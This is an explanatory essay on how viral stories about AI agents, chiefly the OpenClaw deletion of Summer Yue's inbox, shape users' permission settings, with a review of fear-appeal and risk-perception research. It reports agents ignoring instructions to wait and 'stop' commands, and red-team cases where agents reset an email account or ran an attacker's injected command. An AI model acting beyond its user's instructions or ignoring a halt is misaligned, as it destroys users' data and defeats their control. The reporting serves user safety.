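# How viral stories about AI agents affect the way people use and restrict them

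## AI agents, their permission settings and the stories about them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act on a user's behalf, for example by sending messages, deleting files, running programs, using websites or spending money. Users have to decide how much an agent may do without asking. Some of what they know about the risks comes from viral stories, which are accounts of agent misbehaviour that spread widely on social media and may be true, exaggerated or staged. The question is how such stories affect the choices of ordinary users, meaning people who run an agent for their own tasks and choose its settings, rather than an organisation's security staff. After seeing a story, a user might tighten permissions, watch the agent more closely, stop it sooner, uninstall it, or carry on as before.

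### From answering to acting

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an agent as a large language model, the text-generating kind of AI behind ChatGPT, combined with ordinary software that can call and run outside tools. The ability to use tools separates an agent from a chatbot. If someone has several thousand old emails to clear, a chatbot can offer advice on what to keep, or perhaps a search filter to paste into the mail program, but nothing in the mailbox changes until the person does something. An agent with access to the account runs the search itself, reads the results, picks out the messages that seem to match, moves them to the trash, and repeats these steps until it judges the job finished.

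A user can ignore a chatbot's bad suggestion, but an agent's bad decision may already have taken effect by the time anyone reads about it. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for counts as overreach. Managing an inbox is also no longer an unusual task for an agent. *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* (Egbon, 2026) recommended Anthropic's assistant Claude to general readers for this task, and warned them against letting it send mail without their approval.

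### The controls a user has

The table lists the controls roughly in the order a user meets them.

| Control | In an inbox clean-up | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The user connects one mail account, or gives the agent the run of a whole computer | Before harm |
| Permission prompt | The agent asks the user to approve or refuse one action, such as trashing twenty messages | Before each action |
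| Standing rule | The user decides in advance that the agent may always delete mail, may never delete it, or must always ask | Before harm |
| Full auto-approve | The agent deletes without asking the user about each action | At no point: it removes the prompt |
| Automated review | A second AI system checks each deletion and blocks the risky ones | Before each action |
| Sandbox | A closed-off computing environment limits what the agent can reach or damage | Limits harm during the run |
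| Backup | A copy of the mail survives somewhere the agent cannot touch | Repairs harm afterwards |
| Activity log | A record shows which commands the agent ran | During, if someone is watching; otherwise after |
| Stop command | The user halts a run in progress | During harm |
| Revoking passwords and keys | The mail provider stops accepting the agent's login | During or after |
| Uninstalling | The user removes the software | After harm |

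What an agent can access determines much of what can go wrong. *Case Study* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is about OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Unless the user turns on a sandbox, OpenClaw has the same privileges as the person who installed it and can open any file they can. IMDA calls its configuration "permissive by default", while the developers call the defaults "conservative" on OpenClaw's *Security* page. Both descriptions can be fair, because the developers are mainly considering who may contact the agent (most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code), while IMDA is also concerned about what the agent can access when it runs. A user who sees only the word "conservative" could easily miss this difference.

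Permission labels can be misleading in the big commercial products too. Michael and Roesner tested five of these products in May and June 2026. Claude offered three standing rules for each permission: always allow, needs approval, and blocked. With "needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the researchers concluded that a model had reviewed and approved the action without telling the user. The only way they found to turn off this review was to remove the tool. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that also works on the desktop, showed automated review as a setting, which was off by default and applied to either every tool in a session or none. In its chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers could not approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, they could not set any permissions,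 and it accessed Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so these details may be out of date, but a user who reacts to a frightening story by choosing a cautious-sounding option may not get the protection it describes.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built standing rules around consequences that people without a software background can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, the user picks "allow", "ask" or "never". "Allow" and "never" settle the decision in advance, but "ask" brings back the permission prompt every time, so the protection then depends on how carefully the user reads it.

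Sandboxes and backups limit the damage from mistakes that get past other safeguards. IMDA advises running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, and warns that a container, a common lightweight kind of sandbox, may not isolate it well enough alone. Deleted Gmail messages stay in the trash for 30 days, where the user can recover them, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that empties whenever the computer restarts, so a user who reboots in alarm may erase the record of what happened.

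The late controls, which people use in a panic to stop an agent or remove its access, have the most surprising gaps. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists the phrases that abort a task, each of which works only as a message by itself. By default, any other message that arrives mid-run steers the agent instead of stopping it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner could withdraw a session's access to a folder only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. OpenClaw's own uninstaller removes only the background service unless the user selects more. According to Remote OpenClaw, a vendor's site, the access tokens (digital keys) for Google, Slack and Discord stay valid after OpenClaw is uninstalled. Someone who wants to end the agent's access to their email has to cancel it at the mail provider as well.

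### How OpenClaw spread

Peter Steinberger, a veteran developer, released the software in November 2025. It became popular in late January 2026 under the name Clawdbot. At the time, Scientific American's *OpenClaw* described social media testimonies to "AI with hands" and users buying Mac minis to leave running day and night. The software already had more than 116,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than installations. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot. He disliked that name and settled on OpenClaw within days.

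Warnings came almost as fast as the enthusiasm. Alarming screenshots also came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Koi Security, a firm whose counts IMDA cites, found 341 malicious "skills", or downloadable add-ons for the agent, on OpenClaw's public marketplace on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. On 12 February, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune an expert's advice that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw. Three days later, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server, Fortune (2026) reported. Executives at Meta and other companies had meanwhile banned the agent from work machines, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*.

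None of this visibly stopped OpenClaw's growth. The United Nations University (UNU) later put its count at 247,000 stars, and by late April a vulnerability database listed more than 400 security flaws related to it. In China, people rushed to install OpenClaw, and a wave of them later uninstalled it. Users had already had a month of warnings by the last week of February, so anyone measuring the effect of a single story cannot assume that the most famous post caused a change in behaviour after that date.

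### Summer Yue's inbox

The most famous post came from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. On 22 February 2026 (US time), Yue wrote on X that she had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

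Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, includes the post, a description of its screenshot and Yue's later explanation. Yue had used the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was far larger, and its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens earlier material because a language model can hold only so much text at once. That limit covers all the data the agent handles as well as the conversation (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). By Yue's account, compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the agent went ahead without her approval.

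The screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands until she reached the computer and killed the processes by hand. Afterwards it produced an apology and wrote itself a permanent rule to show a plan and get approval first. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes both. The new rule is an improvement because it went into a memory file that survives compaction, but it is still a written instruction to the model. IMDA advises enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible, because written instructions can be bypassed or "forgotten".

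The best lesson in the story is that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and Yan opens a research paper with this point. Readers could also learn that a few good weeks on a small test are weak evidence of how an agent will perform in real use. Both lessons are true and useful. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, the post reached close to 10 million views, which few security manuals do.

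Yue's post left out a good deal, including how to stop OpenClaw, so readers would suppose that no message from a phone could do it. Other users told her that "stop", sent alone, triggers a hard-coded halt. Her own wording probably wasn't among the accepted phrases, because version 2026.2.24, which the Openclaw Newsletter listed in the same issue as her story, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". OpenClaw's release notes also give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of the punctuation it would now accept. The notes don't mention Yue, so the connection is an inference, but the list is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the inference is right, the story led OpenClaw to accept more stop phrases from everyone who installed the update, whether or not they had heard of her.

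Yue also did not say in the post how much mail she lost or whether she recovered it. The agent's commands moved messages to Gmail's trash, so she may well have had 30 days to recover them. Retellings made their own claims about the loss. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) put it at hundreds of emails. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* described it as her "entire inbox", as did the researcher Kate Crawford on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, although the commands in the screenshot spared recent mail and the keep list. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* said the agent nearly erased her professional correspondence, although Tom's Hardware reported that the account was personal.

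The cause is also less certain than most versions of the story suggest. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she wrote that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. Readers also could not learn from a single post how many other inboxes OpenClaw had tidied without incident. Krebs on Security (2026) retold the episode with some amusement, but it took seriously the fact that users were leaving the control panels of their OpenClaw installations open to the internet. A better stop command or more careful instructions to the agent would not fix that problem.

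Yue was an expert and an early adopter, and readers can draw different conclusions from her job title. Ahmed asked what hope there was for everyone else if a director of superintelligence at Meta had trouble. Commenters criticized Yue for a basic error, and she agreed, calling it a "rookie mistake" that came from overconfidence. Readers who agree with Ahmed may remove the agent's access to their email altogether, while those who agree with the commenters may decide that they would have set it up properly and change nothing.

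There are three main views of how such stories affect the people who hear them. One is that they teach useful caution, because a vivid failure shows users a danger they would never have read about in the documentation. Another is that they distort judgment, because people remember the spectacular case and misjudge both how likely it is and which setting would prevent it. The third is that they matter less than habit and default settings, because users approve most of an agent's requests and leave the settings unchanged.

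## The view that viral stories teach useful caution

The argument for viral stories is that they help users choose permissions for software whose mistakes are unfamiliar. A user can see that an agent has access to a mailbox, but has to imagine what it might do there. Someone else's account of a failure takes a minute to read and shows the user some of what could go wrong before it happens to their own mailbox.

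### What users cannot foresee

Agents can surprise specialists too. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks that February trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a made-up password to keep secret, then pressed it to delete the email about the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher twice approved what the agent called the "nuclear" option, the agent reset its email account and lost access to its mail. Few owners would think to write a standing rule against that. In a more ordinary failure, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering the same messages because nobody had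 told it when to stop.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such things happen. They argue that showing a system is safe takes a lot of evidence, while one concrete counterexample is enough to show that it is vulnerable. A single viral story is useful for the same reason. Yue's post doesn't show how often agents ignore an instruction to wait, but readers can no longer assume that they never do. This holds only if the story is true, because a staged failure is not a counterexample.

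The conditions were harsher than most users would create. The agents could run any command, and people other than their owners could talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. But the team kept each agent on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer), away from anyone's personal files.

Few computer users receive any explicit security training, so they pick up much of what they know by chance (Rader and Wash, *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*). Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012), in *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, surveyed students about the security stories they had heard. Most had learned lessons from incidents that family and friends described, the stories affected their later decisions, and many passed them on. Pfeffer and colleagues (2022), in *Replication*, repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education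 and confirmed many of the findings. They also found that younger and more educated people were less likely to change their thinking after a story. Early users of agents currently have the most need for such stories, but they are probably mostly young and well educated, so the stories may affect them least.

Both surveys depend on people's own accounts of what influenced them, and a friend's story may affect people more than a stranger's post. Fennell and Wash (2019), in *Do Stories Help People Adopt Two-factor Authentication*, came closer to a direct test by showing people stories meant to persuade them to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Across three studies, the stories made people willing to turn it on, but Fennell and Wash could not work out why, and willing people may still not do it.

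### The argument from carelessness

In December 2025, a little over two months before Yue's post, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without "headline-grabbing examples" of real economic harm. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. Willison raised the question while recommending an essay by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, about the normalisation of deviance. Diane Vaughan coined this term for what happens when an organisation relaxes a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and it gradually comes to treat the relaxed version as normal. This process contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger thinks AI companies are repeating it by letting unreliable systems take consequential actions because "it worked last time", and by mistaking the lack of a successful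 attack for good security.

The same thing could happen to one person with an agent. She reads the first few permission prompts carefully and finds nothing wrong. She starts approving without reading, has no problems, and switches to full auto-approve. She then takes each day without trouble as more evidence that the setting is safe, although the agent may just not have met the situation in which it fails. Yue's overconfidence after her trial on the small inbox fits this pattern. A story about someone else's agent failing gives such users an example of failure that their own experience lacks.

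Vaughan and Rehberger were writing about organisations, so applying the idea to individuals extends their argument. The interruption may also be brief, because someone who tightens her settings after reading a story soon goes back to uneventful use. If uneventful use causes the carelessness, a story will have a lasting effect only if other stories follow it or if it prompts a change that needs no further attention.

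Before agents were in wide use, Barlow (2022) made a broader version of the argument in *AI's 'SolarWinds Moment' Will Occur; It's Just a Matter of When*, writing that a series of negative headlines can "amplify our awareness of lurking vulnerabilities". Barlow's examples include tighter bank regulation after 2008 and safety improvements at nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident. Institutions made those changes, so a closer comparison is the many people who changed their own settings after strangers intruded on Zoom calls.

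### User posts as early warnings

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that official incident records, which would otherwise be a more reliable guide than social media, do not keep up with events. Expert lists of AI harms take long consultations to write and update, and they rely on academic literature and media reports that may miss new problems. The researchers therefore used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from an 18-month period. In one post, a user came back to find that an agent had deleted their whole home directory, the folder that holds a person's files. In another, a coding agent hit an installation error and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave an attacker access to the computer. An ordinary user would be very unlikely to anticipate the second problem.

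Rowe and colleagues treat such posts as "early-warning signals" that researchers should follow up with other methods, and they note that Reddit overrepresents young, male, American and highly educated people. In a check of 50 posts that their filter had accepted, about three in ten were not about AI harms.

The study gives good reason to collect users' stories, but it does not show that viral stories teach useful caution, because it did not measure what readers did after seeing them. A research team that reads hundreds of thousands of posts can notice a new kind of failure early and tell developers about it, while an ordinary user sees one or two posts, and sees those because they spread well.

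### When fear leads to protection

Health psychologists have studied for decades whether frightening people makes them protect themselves. They call a message that combines a danger with a recommendation a fear appeal. Rogers (1975) proposed protection motivation theory, in which the effect depends on three beliefs: how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response works. In the original version these multiply:

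motivation to protect oneself = severity × probability × effectiveness of the response

People have no motivation to take a precaution if they see no chance of harm, think the harm wouldn't matter, or think the precaution wouldn't work. A reader who is sure that an agent will delete her files, and would be devastated if it did, still does nothing if she thinks no precaution would help. According to Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, Rogers revised the theory in 1983 to include self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can carry out the response), the drawbacks of the response and the rewards of carrying on as before. For someone with an agent, the main drawback is time spent answering permission prompts, and the reward is having their inbox tidied automatically.

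The theory has a mixed record with computer security. Newcastle University cites one study in which only self-efficacy (people's confidence that they could back up their data) and the belief that backups work directly affected their intention to make them. In a study of anti-spyware software, every belief except self-efficacy predicted intention. The backup result is more relevant here because it suggests that making deletion seem worse or more likely would do little by itself to make people intend to back up their data.

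Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. She first set it out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) explains that people first judge the threat, and stop there if it seems trivial or irrelevant. If it seems serious, they then judge whether a response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who are confident on both counts control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. People who lack that confidence control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or deciding that someone is manipulating them. Witte uses the term "critical point" for the moment when perceived threat starts to exceed perceived efficacy.

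Telling people about a remedy does not work either if they do not feel threatened. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. Testing for it was simple and cheap, and US authorities urged most households to do it in 1988, but few people responded because they did not feel at risk. An agent's security manual may have the same problem, because it lists sandboxes and backups for readers who do not yet have a reason to worry. A viral story could give them one.

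### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with a group that received a milder message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The frightening messages had a modest but real effect, shifting scores by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction of the message's advice. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

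| Comparison in the meta-analysis | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message says that the response works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Advice is to do something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Advice is to do something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
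| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

The results support a weaker version of Witte's model. Fear appeals had roughly twice the effect when they included reassurance about the response, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which they backfired. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary of the model for health communicators, warns that a message with no remedy can backfire. Messages reliably changed behaviour when they stressed the audience's own risk as well as how bad the outcome would be, but not when they stressed only the outcome. Yue's job title may have made readers feel more at risk.

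Using agents safely involves both one-time and repeated actions. A user sets up a sandbox, an automatic backup or a standing rule once, but has to keep reading permission prompts carefully through hundreds of dull approvals. If the finding about these two kinds of action carries over to agents, a story should be better at getting people to change a setting than at keeping them watchful. That would also help with the problem of caution wearing off, because the setting would stay in place.

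Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the reassurance more closely in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, many of them from the same studies. Messages that said the response works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not. Telling people they could carry out the response made no measurable difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). This does not quite contradict the finding about backups, because believing in one's own ability is different from reading a sentence of encouragement. Very few of the studies varied the encouragement separately, so the question is still open.

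None of this research was about AI agents. Most of the messages concerned health, and more than half of the samples in the 2015 meta-analysis were university students. The effect was about the same for messages on other subjects, which is weak evidence that it would also hold for stories about AI agents. But all the studies were experiments, and Tannenbaum and colleagues left to future research whether fear appeals work differently on social media.

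### Two posts about one deletion

Suppose that an agent deletes someone's photographs while freeing up disk space. The owner might post this (both posts are invented):

> Asked my agent to free up some space and it deleted eight years of family photos. Then it told me the job was done. Nobody is ready for this.

Or the owner might post this:

> I asked my agent to free up some space and it deleted eight years of family photos. I got them all back from a drive I keep unplugged. The agent now gets one folder of copies and can't open anything else.

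The threat is much the same in both posts, though a little milder in the second because the photographs survived. Under Witte's model, readers of the first post have to judge from what they already know whether anything can be done. A programmer with backups will probably think of checking them. Someone who has never made a backup may pass the critical point, decide that the owner must have done something stupid or that their own agent would never behave like that, and leave its permissions unchanged.

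A frightened reader of the first post can at least stop using the agent. In the model's terms, this counts as controlling the danger, and it is a sensible choice for someone who has little need for an agent. Someone who relies on one, however, loses a useful tool even though a narrower restriction might have been enough.

The second post names two precautions, and the owner's recovered photographs are evidence that one of them works. Based on Bigsby and Albarracín's results, that evidence should matter more than an assurance that anyone could do the same. Both precautions are also easy to picture, which helps. Gerber (2025) reported in *Social and emotional dimensions of security and privacy user engagement* that security tasks left people frustrated, afraid and overwhelmed, and that they wanted simpler tasks and tangible evidence that their actions had made a difference.

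The meta-analyses measured whether advice persuaded people, not whether it worked. A confident post recommending a useless setting might persuade readers just as well as one recommending a useful setting. Yue's instruction to wait, for example, sounded sensible but did not work.

### Posts that carry no remedy

Yue's post, which left out how to stop the agent, was closer to the first invented example than to the second. Critics of the optimistic view can reasonably say that most viral posts are like this, because people share the alarming part. They seem to be relying on impression rather than a count, but in 1995 Witte made the same complaint about risk messages in general, writing that the part about what to do is "often missing".

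Fear appeals without reassurance still had an effect of 0.21, but this supports the view that viral stories teach useful caution less than it seems to. Tannenbaum and colleagues defined a fear appeal as a message that urges its audience to adopt a recommendation, so even the messages without reassurance included one. A post that reads only "nobody is ready for this" has no recommendation, so the figure does not apply to it.

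A better response is that the fix often comes after the post. In Yue's case the replies supplied the stop command, and anyone who followed the discussion got a fairly good lesson in agent safety. But someone who saw only the screenshot, or heard the story at a conference, became afraid without learning what to do. Experienced users can often work out the advice themselves, but the newcomers who can't are also the least likely to read the replies.

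## The view that viral stories distort judgment of risk

A newcomer who sees only the screenshot may also misjudge the danger, because a vivid post can make harm seem likely without showing how often it happens. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this kind of error for more than fifty years, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power and toxic waste. Some of their ideas apply better than others to an AI agent with access to someone's email.

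### Judging by what comes to mind

People use the availability heuristic when they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, considered this a reasonable shortcut because common events are usually easier to recall. It fails when examples are easy to recall for some other reason. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, such as "cake".

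In another of their experiments, participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Similarly, an agent deleting the email of a director at Meta is easier to remember than one deleting an unknown accountant's, and may weigh more when a reader estimates how often agents delete email.

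Tversky and Kahneman also imagined a clinician judging whether a depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. Past patients who attempted suicide are the easiest to remember, so the clinician may overlook the much larger number of depressed patients who did not. People reading about agents have less information than the clinician, because hardly anyone posts about an agent that tidied an inbox without incident.

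People make similar errors about causes of death. The essay *Availability*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and others in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders.

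Someone who has run an agent every day for six months, however, can easily recall dozens of uneventful sessions. The availability heuristic therefore predicts that newcomers will overestimate the danger after a story, while regular users may go on underestimating it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people at Harvard, offers a hint of this difference. Their average estimate of the risk rose by six percentage points after the event, although 54 of them did not change their answer. Estimates were similar across levels of prior familiarity before the event, but afterwards the more familiar people gave lower ones. The event was about human survival, not agents, and the audience may have heard good arguments, so the rise is not itself evidence of distortion.

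### How little one case reveals about frequency

Suppose that 10 million people use agents and that each year 1 in 10,000 of them has an agent delete important data. That makes 1,000 cases a year that someone could post about. If the risk were ten times lower, there would still be 100. A viral case is likely at either rate, so readers can learn little from one about which rate is right.

A viral story about an AI agent deleting data is weak evidence of how often such deletions happen, and how weak depends on how easily posts spread. If each deletion independently has a chance *v* of going viral, the chance that at least one of *n* deletions goes viral is 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ.

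| Assumed chance that a case goes viral | At least one viral case among 1,000 deletions | At least one among 100 deletions | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.01 |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |

The ratio measures how strongly one viral case supports the higher rate. Suppose a reader initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. If 1 case in 100 goes viral, seeing a viral story should raise her confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 61%. If only 1 in 1,000 does, her confidence should rise to 87%. The argument is therefore strongest when agents are widely used and stories about them spread easily.

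A reader could learn more by counting separate cases over a year. If 1 case in 100 goes viral, she should expect about ten viral cases a year at the higher rate and one at the lower. But she may mistake ten retellings of one deletion for ten deletions, or count a staged post as a real case.

Even the higher rate is low for any one user. If losing the files would cost her $5,000, her expected loss is 50 cents a year at the higher rate and five cents at the lower, too little to justify spending much time on permission prompts. An average can be misleading, though, because someone who gives an agent full access to a computer with no backup faces more danger than someone who lets it read one folder.

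The best reply is that a story can still reveal a kind of failure nobody had considered. Tversky and Kahneman's own paper supports this by quoting a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and took little account of floods larger than the recent ones. The availability heuristic leads people to underestimate risks they have no example of. Before Yue's post, few users would have wondered whether compaction could remove an instruction. Anyone who read her explanation could check whether their own agent depended on such an instruction, and that was worth doing at either rate. The first story about a type of failure is therefore much more useful than the tenth. But the decision to give up the agent altogether does depend on how often the failure happens.

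### Dread and unfamiliarity

People's sense of risk also depends on what kind of danger they think they face. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate hazards on scales such as how new, voluntary, controllable and likely to kill each one was. They collected more than 50,000 ratings, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which scales tend to rise and fall together.

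The two main factors were dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combined lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe, and ratings of it were closely related to how risky people thought a hazard was. Unfamiliarity combined novelty with harm that is delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on almost every undesirable trait. People saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and less catastrophic.

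*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives a longer list of traits that make a risk less acceptable. A story like Yue's has only some of the traits on the two lists.

| Trait that makes a risk seem worse | Fit with a story about a deleted inbox |
|---|---|
| Lack of control | Strong, if the agent carries on after "stop" |
| Novelty | Strong for newcomers, weaker for regular users |
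| Poorly understood cause | Strong, because few readers know about compaction |
| Known victim | Strong |
| Irreversible harm | Partial, because the mail may still be in the trash |
| Involuntary exposure | Weak, because the user installed the agent and gave it access |
| Death or catastrophe | Weak, because the loss is one person's mail |

Unfamiliarity therefore fits better than dread, although one feature of dread, the lack of control, does fit. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) describes AI in general as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but this is a premise of its argument, not a result.

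Worried users also write about control. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. The most common concern was difficulty controlling one's own use, but fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. People join these communities because they are already worried, and most of the posts were about chatbots, so the study is weak evidence about the average person with an agent.

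Agents apologise and appear to want things, unlike the hazards Slovic studied. An apology like the one Yue received makes it sound as though the agent understood the rule and chose to break it, but by her account compaction had removed the instruction. Readers who think the agent disobeyed may respond with firmer orders, which would not have helped. If they understand that the instruction was lost, they will look for a limit that the software enforces.

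It is unclear whether human-like behaviour makes an agent seem more or less dangerous. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that human-like design affects perceived risk but does not consistently raise or lower it. The paper also describes earlier work in which researchers put human eyes on gambling machines. The eyes made people who felt powerless see more risk and people who felt powerful see less. If the same is true of agents, an apology from one might reassure someone who stopped it in time and alarm someone who could not.

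### How perceived risk grows or shrinks as people pass it on

In experiments like Tversky and Kahneman's, people judge alone. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why events with minor physical consequences sometimes cause enormous public concern. They compared society to a stereo receiver. In their account, a signal about a risk passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, activists, public agencies and friends, and each one strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others and passes on the result.

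The first stage is the transfer of information. Kasperson and colleagues thought four properties of the information matter: how much of it there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what its symbols suggest. Yue's post had a huge audience, a dramatic comparison and a victim with a symbolic job title, and some retellings exaggerated the loss. Dispute fits the case less well, because Kasperson and colleagues had in mind experts who contradict one another until the public doubts that anyone understands the hazard, whereas Yue's commenters argued mainly about who was at fault.

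In the second stage, people interpret the information and respond. They use shortcuts such as availability, compare their views with those of their friends and social groups, and may start to avoid anything associated with the hazard. They also consider what the event suggests about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its "signal value". A train crash that kills many people can cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more if it suggests that nobody is in control. An agent that ignores "stop" therefore has high signal value, even if all the mail can be recovered.

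The effects can then spread to products that had no part in the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, including cheese from rival French producers. Someone who reads about OpenClaw and restricts a different agent is reacting in a similar way. The restriction makes sense if both agents rely on written instructions that they can lose, but less sense if the problem was OpenClaw's short list of stop phrases.

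Public reaction can also lower or raise the physical risk. Yue's post probably led OpenClaw to add stop phrases, which made it a little safer. But Kasperson and colleagues note that after the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest phases of operation.

The framework has two weaknesses as an account of viral stories. It gives a large role to institutions between an event and the public, whereas Yue and the users who replied to her reached readers directly. The more serious problem is that Kasperson and colleagues deny there is a "true" risk that society distorts. They think public concern can correct a technical estimate that leaves out real harms, and they give equal weight to the opposite process, in which serious hazards such as smoking get too little attention. Anyone who cites them to show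 that stories distort judgment needs a separate argument about what the right judgment would be.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein explain how a belief about a risk can keep spreading without new evidence, through what they call an availability cascade. When people express a belief, others recall it more easily and find it more plausible as a result, so more people express it. Some people adopt the belief because they lack information and assume others know better. Others pretend to agree, or keep their doubts to themselves, to protect their reputation.

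Suppose four colleagues use the same agent. Ana and Ben read about a deletion and tell the others that the agent is dangerous. Carla thinks the story is exaggerated but shares it anyway to avoid looking careless. Dev has no opinion. He sees three colleagues who seem worried, concludes that they cannot all be wrong, and uninstalls the agent. He might have kept it if Carla had said what she thought. None of them has behaved foolishly, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that someone who knows little about a subject can rationally rely on what other people appear to believe.

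Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and include activists, companies and officials. A firm that sells monitoring software has a reason to publicise agent disasters, just as the maker of an agent has a reason to publicise the agent's successes. Such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. A cascade can also make people complacent, because they find it harder to hold on to their own doubts as doubts disappear from public discussion. For example, a programmer who still reads every permission prompt may prefer not to mention it in a group that treats full auto-approve as normal.

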